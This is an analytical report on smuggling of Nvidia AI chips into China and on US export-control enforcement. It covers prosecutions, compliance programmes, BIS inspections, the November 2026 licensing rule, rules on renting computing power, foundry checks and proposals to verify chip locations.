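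A cloud company with Chinese customers, such as Megaspeed, might buy thousands of servers to rent out or to send to China, and its purchase orders would look the same either way. Megaspeed's total purchases are therefore not an estimate of smuggling, and neither are CBS's findings. In December, CBS also reported in *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026) that one of Nvidia's "core" partners is part-owned by China and works with four blacklisted Chinese entities. These reports are good evidence that American ownership checks miss Chinese influence, but they do not establish that the companies broke export law.

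### How many chips get through

The best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling into China comes from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because they relied heavily on press reports of particular sellers and deals and had to judge how much of the trade those reports missed.

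The Financial Times used a narrower method in July 2025, drawing on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade. It concluded that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in three months that year. If an eight-chip server sold there for about $500,000, $1 billion would have bought around 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips. The estimate is a minimum because reporters could count only the deals they learned about.

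Prosecutors later alleged that one ring sent $510 million of Super Micro servers to China in about three weeks of the same spring. That is roughly half of the newspaper's minimum for a whole quarter, although the newspaper may have counted some of the same servers. If the allegation is true, the real total was probably well above that minimum.

As another check, the table converts the dollar values in the American prosecutions into numbers of chips, assuming eight chips per server. The Super Micro rows use prices of $300,000 to $500,000 per server, and the other rows use prices from the cases.

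| Case | Alleged value | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, spring 2025 shipments only | $510 million | 8,000 to 14,000 |
| Super Micro, everything Company-1 bought | $2.5 billion | 40,000 to 67,000 |
| Lui | $300 million | 8,500 |
| Gatekeeper, including attempted exports | $160 million | 7,000 |

The three cases cover about 24,000 chips, counting only the spring shipments for Super Micro and using the lower figure for those. If everything Company-1 bought went to China, the total could reach about 82,000 over 2023 to 2025, or 27,000 a year. That yearly figure is a fifth of Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024. Taken at face value, the comparison suggests that prosecutors have so far reached only a small part of the trade. But the share of chips in indictments is a crude measure of the risk to any one smuggler, and that share will rise if investigators uncover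 more old cases.

The estimates could also be too high. A seller in Shenzhen may advertise stock he does not have, and several brokers may offer the same server, so a count of offers can exceed the number of machines. Sales figures by country are unreliable too. Tan said that less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue came from products physically delivered to Singapore, although Nvidia billed much more to companies there. Treating all those billings as shipments would greatly overstate the number of chips available to smuggle from Singapore. Counting RiCloud's purchases as purely American would instead understate the number of chips available to smuggle.

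Figures from 2024 and 2025 may not describe the smuggling trade at the end of 2026. BIS has since approved almost 880,000 chips for export to China, more than six times the median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. If Beijing lets in the waiting H200s, Chinese buyers will have less reason to pay a premium for smuggled ones. They will still have no lawful way to import Blackwell chips, so smugglers would probably concentrate on those.

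Nvidia has long doubted that smuggling happens on a large scale. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion and pointed out that one of its newest systems weighs nearly two tons. The company has also argued that data centres built from smuggled parts make little economic sense, because Nvidia supports only authorised products. Weight is a fair objection for Nvidia's largest systems, but not for the eight-chip servers in these cases, which freight companies can move in ordinary boxes. The lack of support does disadvantage buyers, but Chinese customers were still paying about 50 per cent above the American price in 2025.

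Huang told senators in December 2026 that Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, and promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. He also said diversion was hard to control because it probably happened with a "customer's customer's customer", according to Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*. This describes the supply chain reasonably well, since Nvidia sells chips to a server maker, which sells servers to a company such as Company-1, and the Chinese buyer comes after that. But Nvidia's failure to find evidence does little to rule out diversion if the scheme included replicas intended to deceive inspectors.

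Huang had a personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, which complicates his testimony. The indictment does not name her or accuse her of wrongdoing, and Attorney General Todd Blanche has said the Justice Department has no evidence that Huang broke the law. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list in June 2025, four months after Super Micro stopped supplying it. The company is now examining possible export control violations and has delayed its quarterly report to investors, according to The Straits Times.

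## Company compliance programmes and government inspections

When a sale of AI servers needs no licence, officials rarely review it before the servers leave. The controls therefore depend on the exporter's compliance programme, which is the procedures, software and people that a company uses to avoid breaking the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025. American exporters made almost 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong alone in fiscal 2024, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). BIS leaves nearly all of the checking to companies because there are too many exports for it to review itself. The number of risky sales that escape review is unclear from these figures, because one licence can cover several shipments and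 most goods need none.

### What a compliance programme contains

The EAR do not generally require a company to have a formal compliance programme, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes guidelines for one. Its *Export Compliance Programs (ECPs)* lists eight elements: support from senior management, a risk assessment at least once a year, written procedures for deciding whether a sale needs a licence, record-keeping, training, audits, a process for handling violations, and regular updates. The table applies the main practical elements to a sale of AI servers.

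| Part | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Servers that contain a controlled chip | Who will use them |
| List screening | A buyer or forwarder on a US restricted list | A new company, or an unlisted front for a listed one |
| Customer checks | A false address, a Chinese parent, too little electrical power | Forged papers that nobody checks with the supposed issuer |
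| Training and escalation | Doubts that a salesperson would otherwise keep quiet about | Doubts that a senior manager overrules |
| Records | Repeat orders that exceed what the buyer could install | Anything that happens after delivery |
| Audits | Missing servers and skipped checks | Goods that someone has arranged for the visit |

Escalation matters most for large orders, because a compliance officer who holds such a shipment needs the backing of a manager outside the sales department.

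### Where programmes fail

Sales staff often lose money when a compliance check blocks a sale. A salesperson on a 1 per cent commission, for example, loses $300,000 if the compliance officer blocks a $30 million order. If the order goes through and BIS fines the company three years later, the salesperson will probably have kept the commission, as salespeople at Cadence may have done. A company could withhold part of the commission until it confirms that the servers are running at the declared site, although honest staff would then wait longer for their money.

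Insiders can do more damage than a careless salesperson because they know which checks the company runs and who runs them. In 2006, Super Micro pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai, according to *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026). It paid about $455,000 to three government departments and set up an in-house export control programme. Two decades later, a co-founder allegedly worked around the company's checks in the server scheme.

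Gerut also describes how the defendants allegedly managed the audits of Company-1, the Southeast Asian buyer. When Super Micro's compliance team began an audit in late 2024, Steven Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor on the company's staff to do it. A stricter audit followed in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that Super Micro's compliance worker was elsewhere at the time, enjoying entertainment paid for by the customer. Willy Sun told Wally Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses, where the defendants had allegedly set out replicas.

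Sun allegedly estimated that staging the servers would take about 100 people, plus forklift operators and a shuttle bus to the hotel. Staging on that scale requires knowing the date and addresses in advance. A seller can reserve the right to short-notice visits in the purchase contract, choose its own auditor and rotate the staff who deal with each customer. The auditor can also pick servers at random and ask the operator to switch them on, which would expose a non-working replica even if its label were perfect.

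List screening works best against customers who use their real names, and it would not find a front company registered last month. Coastal PVA, which makes brushes for chip manufacturing, sold $400,088 of goods to two SMIC companies on the Entity List between 2021 and 2024, largely through distributors. A search of the list would have found both customers. According to Arnold & Porter (2026), BIS alleged that Coastal lacked formal compliance procedures or did not know that the sales needed a licence. BIS set the penalty at $1.7 million, more than four times the value of the goods, which is possible because the fixed sum in the penalty formula applies separately to each small violation.

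Resale is even harder to monitor. A manufacturer may learn something from repair requests or software updates, but a buyer who has secretly sold the servers has a strong incentive not to contact the manufacturer.

### The Exyte settlement

Exyte, the German engineering company that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fined $1.5 million in January 2026, had a gap in its compliance programme. Its Chinese subsidiary was helping to build a chip plant for SMIC Beijing. Between March 2021 and March 2022, the subsidiary arranged for suppliers in China to deliver 884 items to the site, including flowmeters, pressure transmitters and a logic controller, according to the BIS *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*. None of the items was on the Commerce Control List. They needed a licence only because BIS had added SMIC Beijing to the Entity List about 11 weeks before the first delivery.

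The subsidiary's staff knew who the customer was but did not realise that US law could require a licence when a Chinese distributor delivers goods to a Chinese customer inside China. BIS concluded that Exyte's compliance programme did not adequately cover such in-country transfers. Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, described the offence to Congress as "failing to prevent" these transfers. The formal charge was narrower because it rested on the subsidiary's own part in arranging the purchases.

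A compliance programme that checks only outgoing international shipments would miss transfers within a foreign country. Suppose a server maker's Malaysian subsidiary helps a distributor in Penang deliver servers to a data centre in Johor whose parent company is in Shenzhen. The servers never cross a border, so no customs officer sees them and nobody files an export record, but the transfer can still need a US licence.

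Exyte investigated the transfers, reported them to BIS and improved its programme. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke points out that Exyte was fined despite the disclosure, even though the goods were low-technology. The guidelines limit the starting figure for an ordinary violation that a company has disclosed to half the value of the goods, and the fine was slightly above that. BIS must therefore have treated the case as egregious or raised the starting figure, but it did not explain the calculation in the order.

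### Why looking harder can cost a company

A company that investigates its customers may find a violation it would rather not know about. It must then either report itself or stay silent, and BIS can later hold that silence against it. Suppose a company has unknowingly made one unlawful $10 million sale, and BIS has a 10 per cent chance of finding out on its own. For this example, the table uses the guidelines' limits on starting fines.

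| What the company does | Limit on the fine | Chance of a fine | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not look | $10 million | 10% | $1 million |
| Finds the violation and stays silent, which makes the case egregious | $20 million | 10% | $2 million |
| Finds the violation and reports it, and BIS always imposes a fine | $5 million | 100% | $5 million |
| Finds the violation and reports it, and BIS fines one such company in ten | $5 million | 10% | $0.5 million |

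BIS often settles for a warning instead of a fine. If it fined every company that reported itself, the cheapest choice would be not to look for violations. The bureau reports that in fiscal 2025 it issued 455 warning letters and completed 53 administrative cases, so about one in ten of these outcomes was a formal case. At that rate, looking for violations and reporting them costs a company least. However, the figures include violations that companies did not report, and warnings usually go to minor offenders, so a company that discovered it had sent Blackwell servers to China could not expect the same odds of a warning.

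Deliberately avoiding the facts can also count as knowledge, which would raise the expected fine from the amount in the first row to the $2 million in the second. An early investigation can also prevent further unlawful sales. A company that makes the same mistake once a year for four years commits four violations, and it could have avoided the last three by investigating after the first.

BIS can also reduce a company's fine for having a good compliance programme, even if the programme failed to prevent the violation. This gives a large exporter a reason to pay for compliance staff. The reduction matters much less to a reseller that expects to close before anyone investigates, and BIS most needs to find the servers sold by resellers of this kind.

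### How a government inspection works

BIS inspects some buyers itself through end-use checks, which are visits to foreign parties to find out whether each is "a reliable recipient of U.S. items" (International Trade Administration, *Export Controls*). Officials carry out pre-licence checks before goods ship and post-shipment verifications afterwards. Only 54 of the 1,840 checks that BIS completed in fiscal 2025 took place before shipment.

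The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes how the inspections work. Analysts in the United States search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky transactions. They notify the foreign government, the company or both, and an inspector arranges the visit with the US embassy. The inspector is usually an export control officer, a BIS official stationed abroad, but can be a special agent sent from the United States. During the visit, the inspector looks for the goods, asks how the company uses them and checks whether it has complied with any licence conditions.

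An analyst then records one of three results for a supervisor to approve.

| Result | Meaning | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The inspector found the goods in lawful use | Nothing further |
| Unfavourable | The inspector found signs of diversion or another violation | An internal watch list and an investigation |
| Unverified | The inspector could not complete the check | The watch list, and possibly the public Unverified List |

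BIS may be unable to verify a company that is not at its stated address or cannot produce the goods, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Exports to a company on the Unverified List face extra conditions, and BIS removes the company from the list after a successful check.

American inspectors have no general right of entry abroad, so the United States relies on consent and on the threat of cutting off supplies. Since October 2022, BIS has been able to move a company from the Unverified List to the stricter Entity List if BIS cannot complete a check within 60 days. According to FinIntegrity, this happens when a foreign government blocks the visit. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023) reports that BIS's enforcement chief at the time credited the policy with making China more cooperative. Checks on exports to China and Hong Kong rose from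 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023, though the end of China's pandemic restrictions probably explains part of the increase.

Inspections that depend on a company's consent require advance notice, which gives a dishonest company time to prepare. In December 2025 a BIS officer inspected Company-1's servers in person. Sun allegedly prepared replicas for the visit, introduced himself as "Michael" from the company's law firm, and answered the officer's questions.

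Some inspectors also have a conflict of interest. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, found that trade-promotion staff carry out some of the checks. In GAO's example, an official could help a foreign firearms distributor find American suppliers and later have to inspect the same distributor. An official who promotes American servers would have the same conflict.

### Few inspectors and many servers

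The 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025 covered 73 countries, and export control officers made about 88 per cent of them. Kamlager-Dove (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*, says 11 of these officers were abroad in 2025, with none assigned to dozens of countries. If those 11 made all the officers' checks, each averaged almost 150 a year, or about three a week, while also advising embassies and meeting local companies.

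BIS has begun to grow, and in July 2026 its head asked Congress for much more (Kessler, *FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The 2025 staffing figure comes from GAO, as reported by Export Compliance Daily (*BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says*, 2025).

| | 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
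| Enforcement positions | 247 | 299 | 669 |
| Staff abroad | 11 export control officers | 25 enforcement officials | 65 enforcement officials |

The last row combines two job descriptions, so the number of inspectors may not have more than doubled. Roll Call (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress new agents would pay for themselves through fines. In fiscal 2025 the enforcement unit brought in about three dollars in penalties, forfeitures and restitution for every dollar of its budget. But more than half of that money probably came from Cadence, and another hundred agents would not necessarily find another case as large.

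The trade in AI servers is much larger than these budgets. Company-1 alone bought $2.5 billion of servers in two years, 29 times the enforcement unit's 2025 budget. The chips that BIS has approved for China would fill about 110,000 eight-chip servers. One data centre can hold thousands of servers, though, so an inspector can check many in one trip. If BIS devoted most of its 1,840 annual checks to AI, it could probably visit every large foreign buyer. But it also has to check machine tools, sensors, aircraft parts and much else, and it does not state in its annual report how many visits concerned AI servers.

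The choice of sites matters at least as much as the number of visits. In fiscal 2024, BIS selected 174 exports to China and Hong Kong for a post-shipment check, or about one in 10,000. At that rate, a smuggling ring that made 100 shipments would have about a 1 per cent chance of being checked at least once if BIS chose at random. If good analysis made the ring's shipments 50 times as likely to be chosen, the chance would rise to about 39 per cent.

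The Inspector General examined BIS's checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023 and found the bureau's analysis poor. Most of the analysts interviewed did not know about or use the bureau's main targeting guide. One searched the previous 12 months of transactions, while another searched the previous five years. Analysts went through millions of records largely by hand, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". Of the 157 checks the auditors reviewed, 111 had no supporting evidence in the central system.

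BIS also followed up poorly on its post-shipment checks. Of the 642 it approved in China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024, the Inspector General found 99 still open, including 23 that nobody had carried out. Managers learned of the problem only from the audit. In 13 other cases, analysts had not put companies with unsatisfactory results on the watch list, so those companies could have applied for more American goods without extra scrutiny. BIS rejected the conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement, but accepted both recommendations for closer supervision.

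### More officers and rewards for informants

H.R. 4505, a bill by the California Democrat Sydney Kamlager-Dove, would increase the number of export control officers abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 41 votes to 3 on 22 April 2026. In June Kamlager-Dove offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment would create a five-year programme with at least 30 officers, the number that BIS's head had told Congress he wanted in 2025.

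At the 2025 pace, 30 officers could make about 4,400 checks a year. The amendment calls for coverage of every region, which would fill gaps but might leave too few officers in Southeast Asia, where most of the known server schemes have operated. The amendment also provides no funding. More visits of the same kind would not necessarily have exposed Company-1, which had already received one.

H.R. 6322, by the New Jersey Republican Thomas Kean, would pay whistleblowers and protect them from retaliation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says it approved the bill by 43 votes to 1 on the same day. Press coverage of the December defence bill did not mention H.R. 6322 or H.R. 4505.

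Rewards could help expose elaborate deceptions because these involve many people. If Sun used about 100 people to stage the August audit, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would have been 63 per cent. At 2 per cent each, it would have been 87 per cent. The true figures would be lower, because the workers may not have understood what they were moving and friends tend to stay silent together. But even a small increase in each person's willingness to talk could make a report much more likely.

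The size of the reward would depend on where the money came from. The SEC's programme pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases. At those rates, a tip that led to Cadence's $95.3 million civil penalty would have earned at least $9.5 million. A tip about a shell company with an empty bank account would earn almost nothing unless the government also paid rewards from the value of seized goods. BIS would also need staff to follow up the tips.

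### Enforcement without enough guidance

Critics in Congress argue that the administration is not enforcing its own rules. On 23 July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, used a provision of ECRA to demand BIS's records on AI chip controls. The provision entitles leaders of the relevant committees to information BIS has obtained under the EAR.

Warren's complaint concerned foundries such as TSMC, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). BIS had told them in January 2025 to presume that advanced chips need a licence. Warren argued that this presumption depended on the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, so it had no effect once BIS stopped enforcing that rule. Her legal argument is plausible, and the confusion over the rules in 2026 supports her concern. Her evidence that chips had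 reached China through this gap was weaker, since she relied on reporting that it "may" have let through an unknown number. BIS tightened the duties on foundries in November.

Legis1 reports that Kessler faced criticism from both parties at a July hearing over gaps in enforcement and a stalled Entity List. He pointed to the rise in penalties since 2024 and blamed a lack of staff, saying the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". A shortage of inspectors explains missed visits better than it explains unclear rules, because BIS can rewrite rules without hiring more agents.

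In *Mind the Gap*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Powers (2026) argues that BIS is emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry, and proposes four steps to keep exporters' compliance burden manageable. The change was already under way early in the administration. In March 2025 Kessler told officials to cut back their conversations with industry and prepare for much heavier enforcement against China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek ‘Massive’ Increase in China Penalties* (2025).

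Warren and CSIS mostly describe different companies. Clearer guidance would not stop someone who stages a warehouse with replicas, but it might have prevented the violations at Exyte, whose staff did not know that the rule on in-country transfers applied to them. BIS will review a company's compliance programme for free, usually within 30 days. Each organisation can use the service only once, and only organisations in the United States are eligible, so neither Exyte nor a distributor in Kuala Lumpur would qualify.

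## Rules that rely less on what the buyer says

Since 19 November 2026, sellers have needed a US government licence to ship Blackwell servers to a Malaysian cloud company. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced this requirement in an interim final rule, which took effect before the public could comment on it. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to five countries, restricts data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and tightens the checks that chip foundries must make.

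The Treasury Department and the National Security Council, not BIS, drafted the rule and directed the work, according to BIS's announcement (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before. The rule came a week after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

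### A licence for five countries

The five countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the State Department or the president's national security adviser. The requirement also covers transfers within each country, so a Singapore company needs a licence to sell its servers to another company in Singapore.

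Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Stan says the exporter must do this monthly. The table shows the effect on deliveries of Blackwell servers to Malaysia.

| Buyer in Malaysia | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company with no Chinese owner or customers | No licence in practice | Licence |
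| Data centre of an American company | No licence in practice | No licence, if the exporter reports |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Licence, according to BIS | Licence |
| Malaysian data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Usually no licence | Licence |

In the invented order for 100 servers near Kuala Lumpur, the buyer had a virtual office, a freight forwarder's delivery address and enough electrical power for only 28 machines. Under the old rules, the manufacturer had to decide what those facts meant, and its sales staff would have gained from overlooking them. If the manufacturer shipped the servers, BIS would have seen little more than an electronic export record.

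Under the new rule, the manufacturer has to apply for a licence and name the buyer, the site and the use. BIS can ask for the power contract, send an officer to the site, refuse the application, or approve only 28 servers for one address. If the manufacturer ships without applying, it commits a violation whatever the buyer has signed. If the buyer lies to get the licence, its false statement has reached the government, which makes a charge easier to bring.

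However, BIS still begins with papers that the buyer supplies, and a forged lease can fool a licensing officer as well as a compliance officer. A licence helps because it gives officials time to check before the servers leave, but they have rarely used that time for visits. The rule will achieve much less if BIS reviews the new applications only on paper.

Waiting for a licence costs honest buyers money. If a licence takes 60 days and the money tied up in a $30 million order costs 10 per cent a year, the delay costs about $490,000, or 1.6 per cent of the price. That is much less than the 50 per cent a smuggler might gain, but a cloud company competing with an exempt American rival would notice it.

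Smugglers may also try to use the exemption. Alan Hao Hsu's company in the Gatekeeper case was American, and a similar company could claim to be equipping its own data centre in Johor. BIS could at least use the monthly reports to decide where to look.

CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia's data centres have attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021, and that analysts warn closer scrutiny could slow growth. Singapore's government said it was reviewing the details with US authorities. It also said that it does not condone companies using their links to Singapore to break other countries' laws, according to Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026).

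BIS has given both governments a reason to help. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or a lower status in the US export control system. A country outside the five could also be added if smugglers move there.

### The dispute over Chinese subsidiaries abroad

A licence requirement based on the buyer's country does not cover sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt or Tokyo. The October 2023 rule, which depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent is based, was meant to cover such sales.

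The AI Diffusion Rule added a worldwide licence requirement to the regulations, but BIS soon said it would not enforce the requirement. Sellers then had to work out whether the older ownership requirement still applied. If the unenforced worldwide requirement had replaced it, a Chinese-owned company in Singapore might have been free to buy Blackwell servers.

BIS said in guidance on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence. Critics saw this as closing a loophole, while Trump administration officials denied that one had existed. The November rule has not settled whether the requirement existed before it. In the rule, BIS describes the ownership requirement as already in force "at present". But Morrison Foerster says the rule restores earlier licence requirements for countries of concern, and refers to a "lack of clarity" since May 2025 about which parts of the Diffusion Rule remained valid.

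BIS may be right about the law, but sellers had reason to be confused. Guidance can explain a requirement but can't create one retrospectively, so liability depends on what the regulations required at the time of the sale. A company that sold Blackwell servers to a Chinese subsidiary in March 2026 could still face a civil fine, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that it knew the sale was unlawful. For a sale after 31 May, a claim of ignorance would be much weaker.

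The November rule also requires data centres, foundries and chip exporters to look for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 per cent of a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which owns 60 per cent of a cloud company in Singapore. The Chinese company's economic stake in the cloud company is only 36 per cent, but each holding in the chain is a majority, so it probably controls the business. A seller who checks only the cloud company's direct shareholder would find the Cayman company and miss the Chinese owner.

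Such checks work when the owner appears in a register but are less effective when a nominee holds the shares for someone else. A register alone would not have linked Fortune Global, the company that sent Hsu money, to Shenzhen.

The Affiliates Rule of September 2025, a broader ownership rule, would extend Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. It is suspended until 10 January 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). The delay matters less for Blackwell chips than for ordinary goods such as the flowmeters in the Exyte case, because any company with a Chinese parent already needs a licence for the chips.

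### Renting computing power

Until November, a Chinese developer could often avoid the hardware controls by renting computing capacity. BIS had said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing such capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

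The new rule regulates the renting of computing power by controlling the chips that supply it. It requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if the sender knows that a data centre will use them to supply a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is, including in Germany. BIS will review applications case by case.

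A significant volume is more than 12 million units of total processing performance, added up across the chips concerned. An H200 scores about 15,800 and a B200 about 36,000, so the number of chips needed to reach the threshold is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 759 H200s, or 12,000,000 / 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

With eight chips in each server, 95 H200 servers or 42 B200 servers would exceed it. At $300,000 each, the 42 B200 servers would cost about $12.6 million and form a small cluster by the standards of companies that train leading AI models.

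A customer could try to stay below the limit by renting 41 Blackwell servers from each of ten data centres, for a total of 410. The rule treats facilities as one if they are "linked", meaning they share resources and workloads as a unified whole, so ten unrelated operators might each remain under the threshold. The 410 servers would work fairly well for answering users' questions with a finished model. Training one large model on them would be harder, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and the links between sites would slow them down.

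A data centre that changes its customers after taking delivery also needs a licence, even if it was not a party to the original sale. Operators that were already renting above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". That threat matters to a company that will want the next generation of chips, but it matters little to an operator that already has all the servers it needs.

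Some of these obligations still depend on what the customer says. The operator has to find out who is behind each account, but a Chinese company can rent through a reseller in a third country. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show users of shops and social media. The same chips can also train a language model, so the operator would have to examine the workload or trust the customer's description of it.

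The law firm Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable". Operators accused over an old contract would point to the 2009 and 2014 opinions. Comments on the rule are due by 19 January 2027, and the firm suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how the rule adds linked sites together.

### Chip foundries

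The Sophgo case showed that a foundry can make millions of AI chips for a restricted company without anyone shipping a server. Since January 2025, foundries and packaging firms have had to presume that advanced logic chips are controlled. The South Korean news report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) explains how companies could rebut that presumption and what has changed.

The presumption covers logic chips made with a 16 or 14 nanometre process or a more advanced one. A foundry could overcome it if the US government had approved or authorised the chip's designer. It could also confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, the standard limit, or rely on an approved packaging firm to do so. Smaller designers without official approval mostly depended on those checks.

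| Way to rebut the presumption | Designer in Germany with a German parent | Designer in Singapore, or with a parent in China |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or authorised designer | Available | Available, if the designer qualifies |
| Check by the foundry | Available | Closed |
| Check by an approved packaging firm | Available | Closed |

Designers can no longer use the two checks if they or their ultimate parent are in any of the five countries or in a country of concern such as China or Russia. The change is meant to stop a Chinese group from setting up a design company in Southeast Asia, dividing an AI processor into smaller chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors each, and having a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea make them. Each chip would pass a transistor count, but several together could do the work of a controlled one.

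This is a better check than a declaration because a foundry has the design file and can measure the chip. But measurement did not reveal who was behind the designer, so BIS has replaced it with approval of the designer. Honest start-ups in Singapore are hurt most, since their foundry may refuse them until they obtain that approval. Packaging firms may also lose orders. Six of the 24 approved firms are South Korean, including Samsung. The obvious way for a smuggler to get around the rule would be to register the design company in a country outside the restricted groups, with owners who do not appear to be Chinese.

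### Measuring where a chip is

These rules don't give sellers a way to find out where a server is a year after delivery. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and a group of House members introduced in May 2025, would help by requiring location verification on advanced chips before export. As introduced, it gives the Commerce Department 180 days to impose that requirement. Licence holders would also have to report credible information that a chip had moved, reached another user or been tampered with.

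The bill doesn't prescribe a technique. Researchers have proposed one that uses a signal's travel time. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. The server times both the departure and the return, so the method doesn't rely on the chip's clock.

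No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. In ordinary optical fibre the speed is about 200. If T is the round-trip time and v is the signal's speed, then

greatest possible distance = v × T / 2

The division by two reflects the journey in both directions. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows for 100 kilometres of distance in fibre.

Suppose the Malaysian buyer says its servers are near Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a timing server in Singapore, and a chip replies after 8 milliseconds. If the signal travels through fibre, the chip can be at most 800 kilometres away. Even if its owner had a link that ran at the full speed of light, the limit would be 1,200 kilometres. The chip therefore cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through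 fibre, or 17 at the speed of light.

The chip may not be near Kuala Lumpur either, because a circle with a radius of 800 kilometres around Singapore includes all of peninsular Malaysia, much of Sumatra and the southern tip of Thailand. Real cables take detours and network equipment adds delay, so the chip is usually well inside the circle. If a timing server in Kuala Lumpur received a reply in 1 millisecond, the chip would have to be within 100 kilometres of that server.

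| Reply | Greatest distance in fibre | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms to Kuala Lumpur | 100 km | The chip is in or near the declared city |
| 8 ms to Singapore | 800 km | The chip is in the region and outside mainland China |
| 30 ms to Singapore | 3,000 km | Very little, because both Malaysia and Shenzhen are possible |
| None | No limit | Nothing, though the owner should explain |

The method makes it hard for a smuggler to pass a chip off as closer than it is. He can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but he cannot make the signal from Shenzhen arrive sooner. Relaying the question through a computer in Kuala Lumpur does not help, because the question still has to travel to Shenzhen and back. He would need to extract the chip's secret key and have the computer in Kuala Lumpur sign replies with it, and if every chip has its own key, he would have to do this thousands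 of times. A flaw in the way chips store their keys could make that much easier.

It is easier for a smuggler not to reply at all, by disconnecting the servers from the internet. A bank or a laboratory can also do this for good security reasons, so the check is useful only if someone follows up on missing replies, for example by refusing further sales until an inspector has seen the machines.

Even a perfect reply shows only where the chip is, not who uses or owns it. A chip in Kuala Lumpur replies just as fast when its user is in Beijing or after a Chinese company has bought the data centre. In the border region around Singapore, timing might not even show which country the chip is in.

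### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that the company's chips should have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. He wrote that a built-in means of outside control would be a weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and that it would damage confidence in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in access for law enforcement that the US government promoted in the 1990s. Researchers found flaws in it, and buyers did not want it.

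That is a strong case against a kill switch, which an attacker could use to shut down a hospital's or a bank's computers. It is a weaker case against a timing check, because the chip only has to sign a number, which doesn't require access to the user's data or any ability to turn the chip off. Still, new code that handles secret keys can contain mistakes. The bill as introduced would also require officials to study further security mechanisms, so Nvidia has some reason to expect more demands after location checks.

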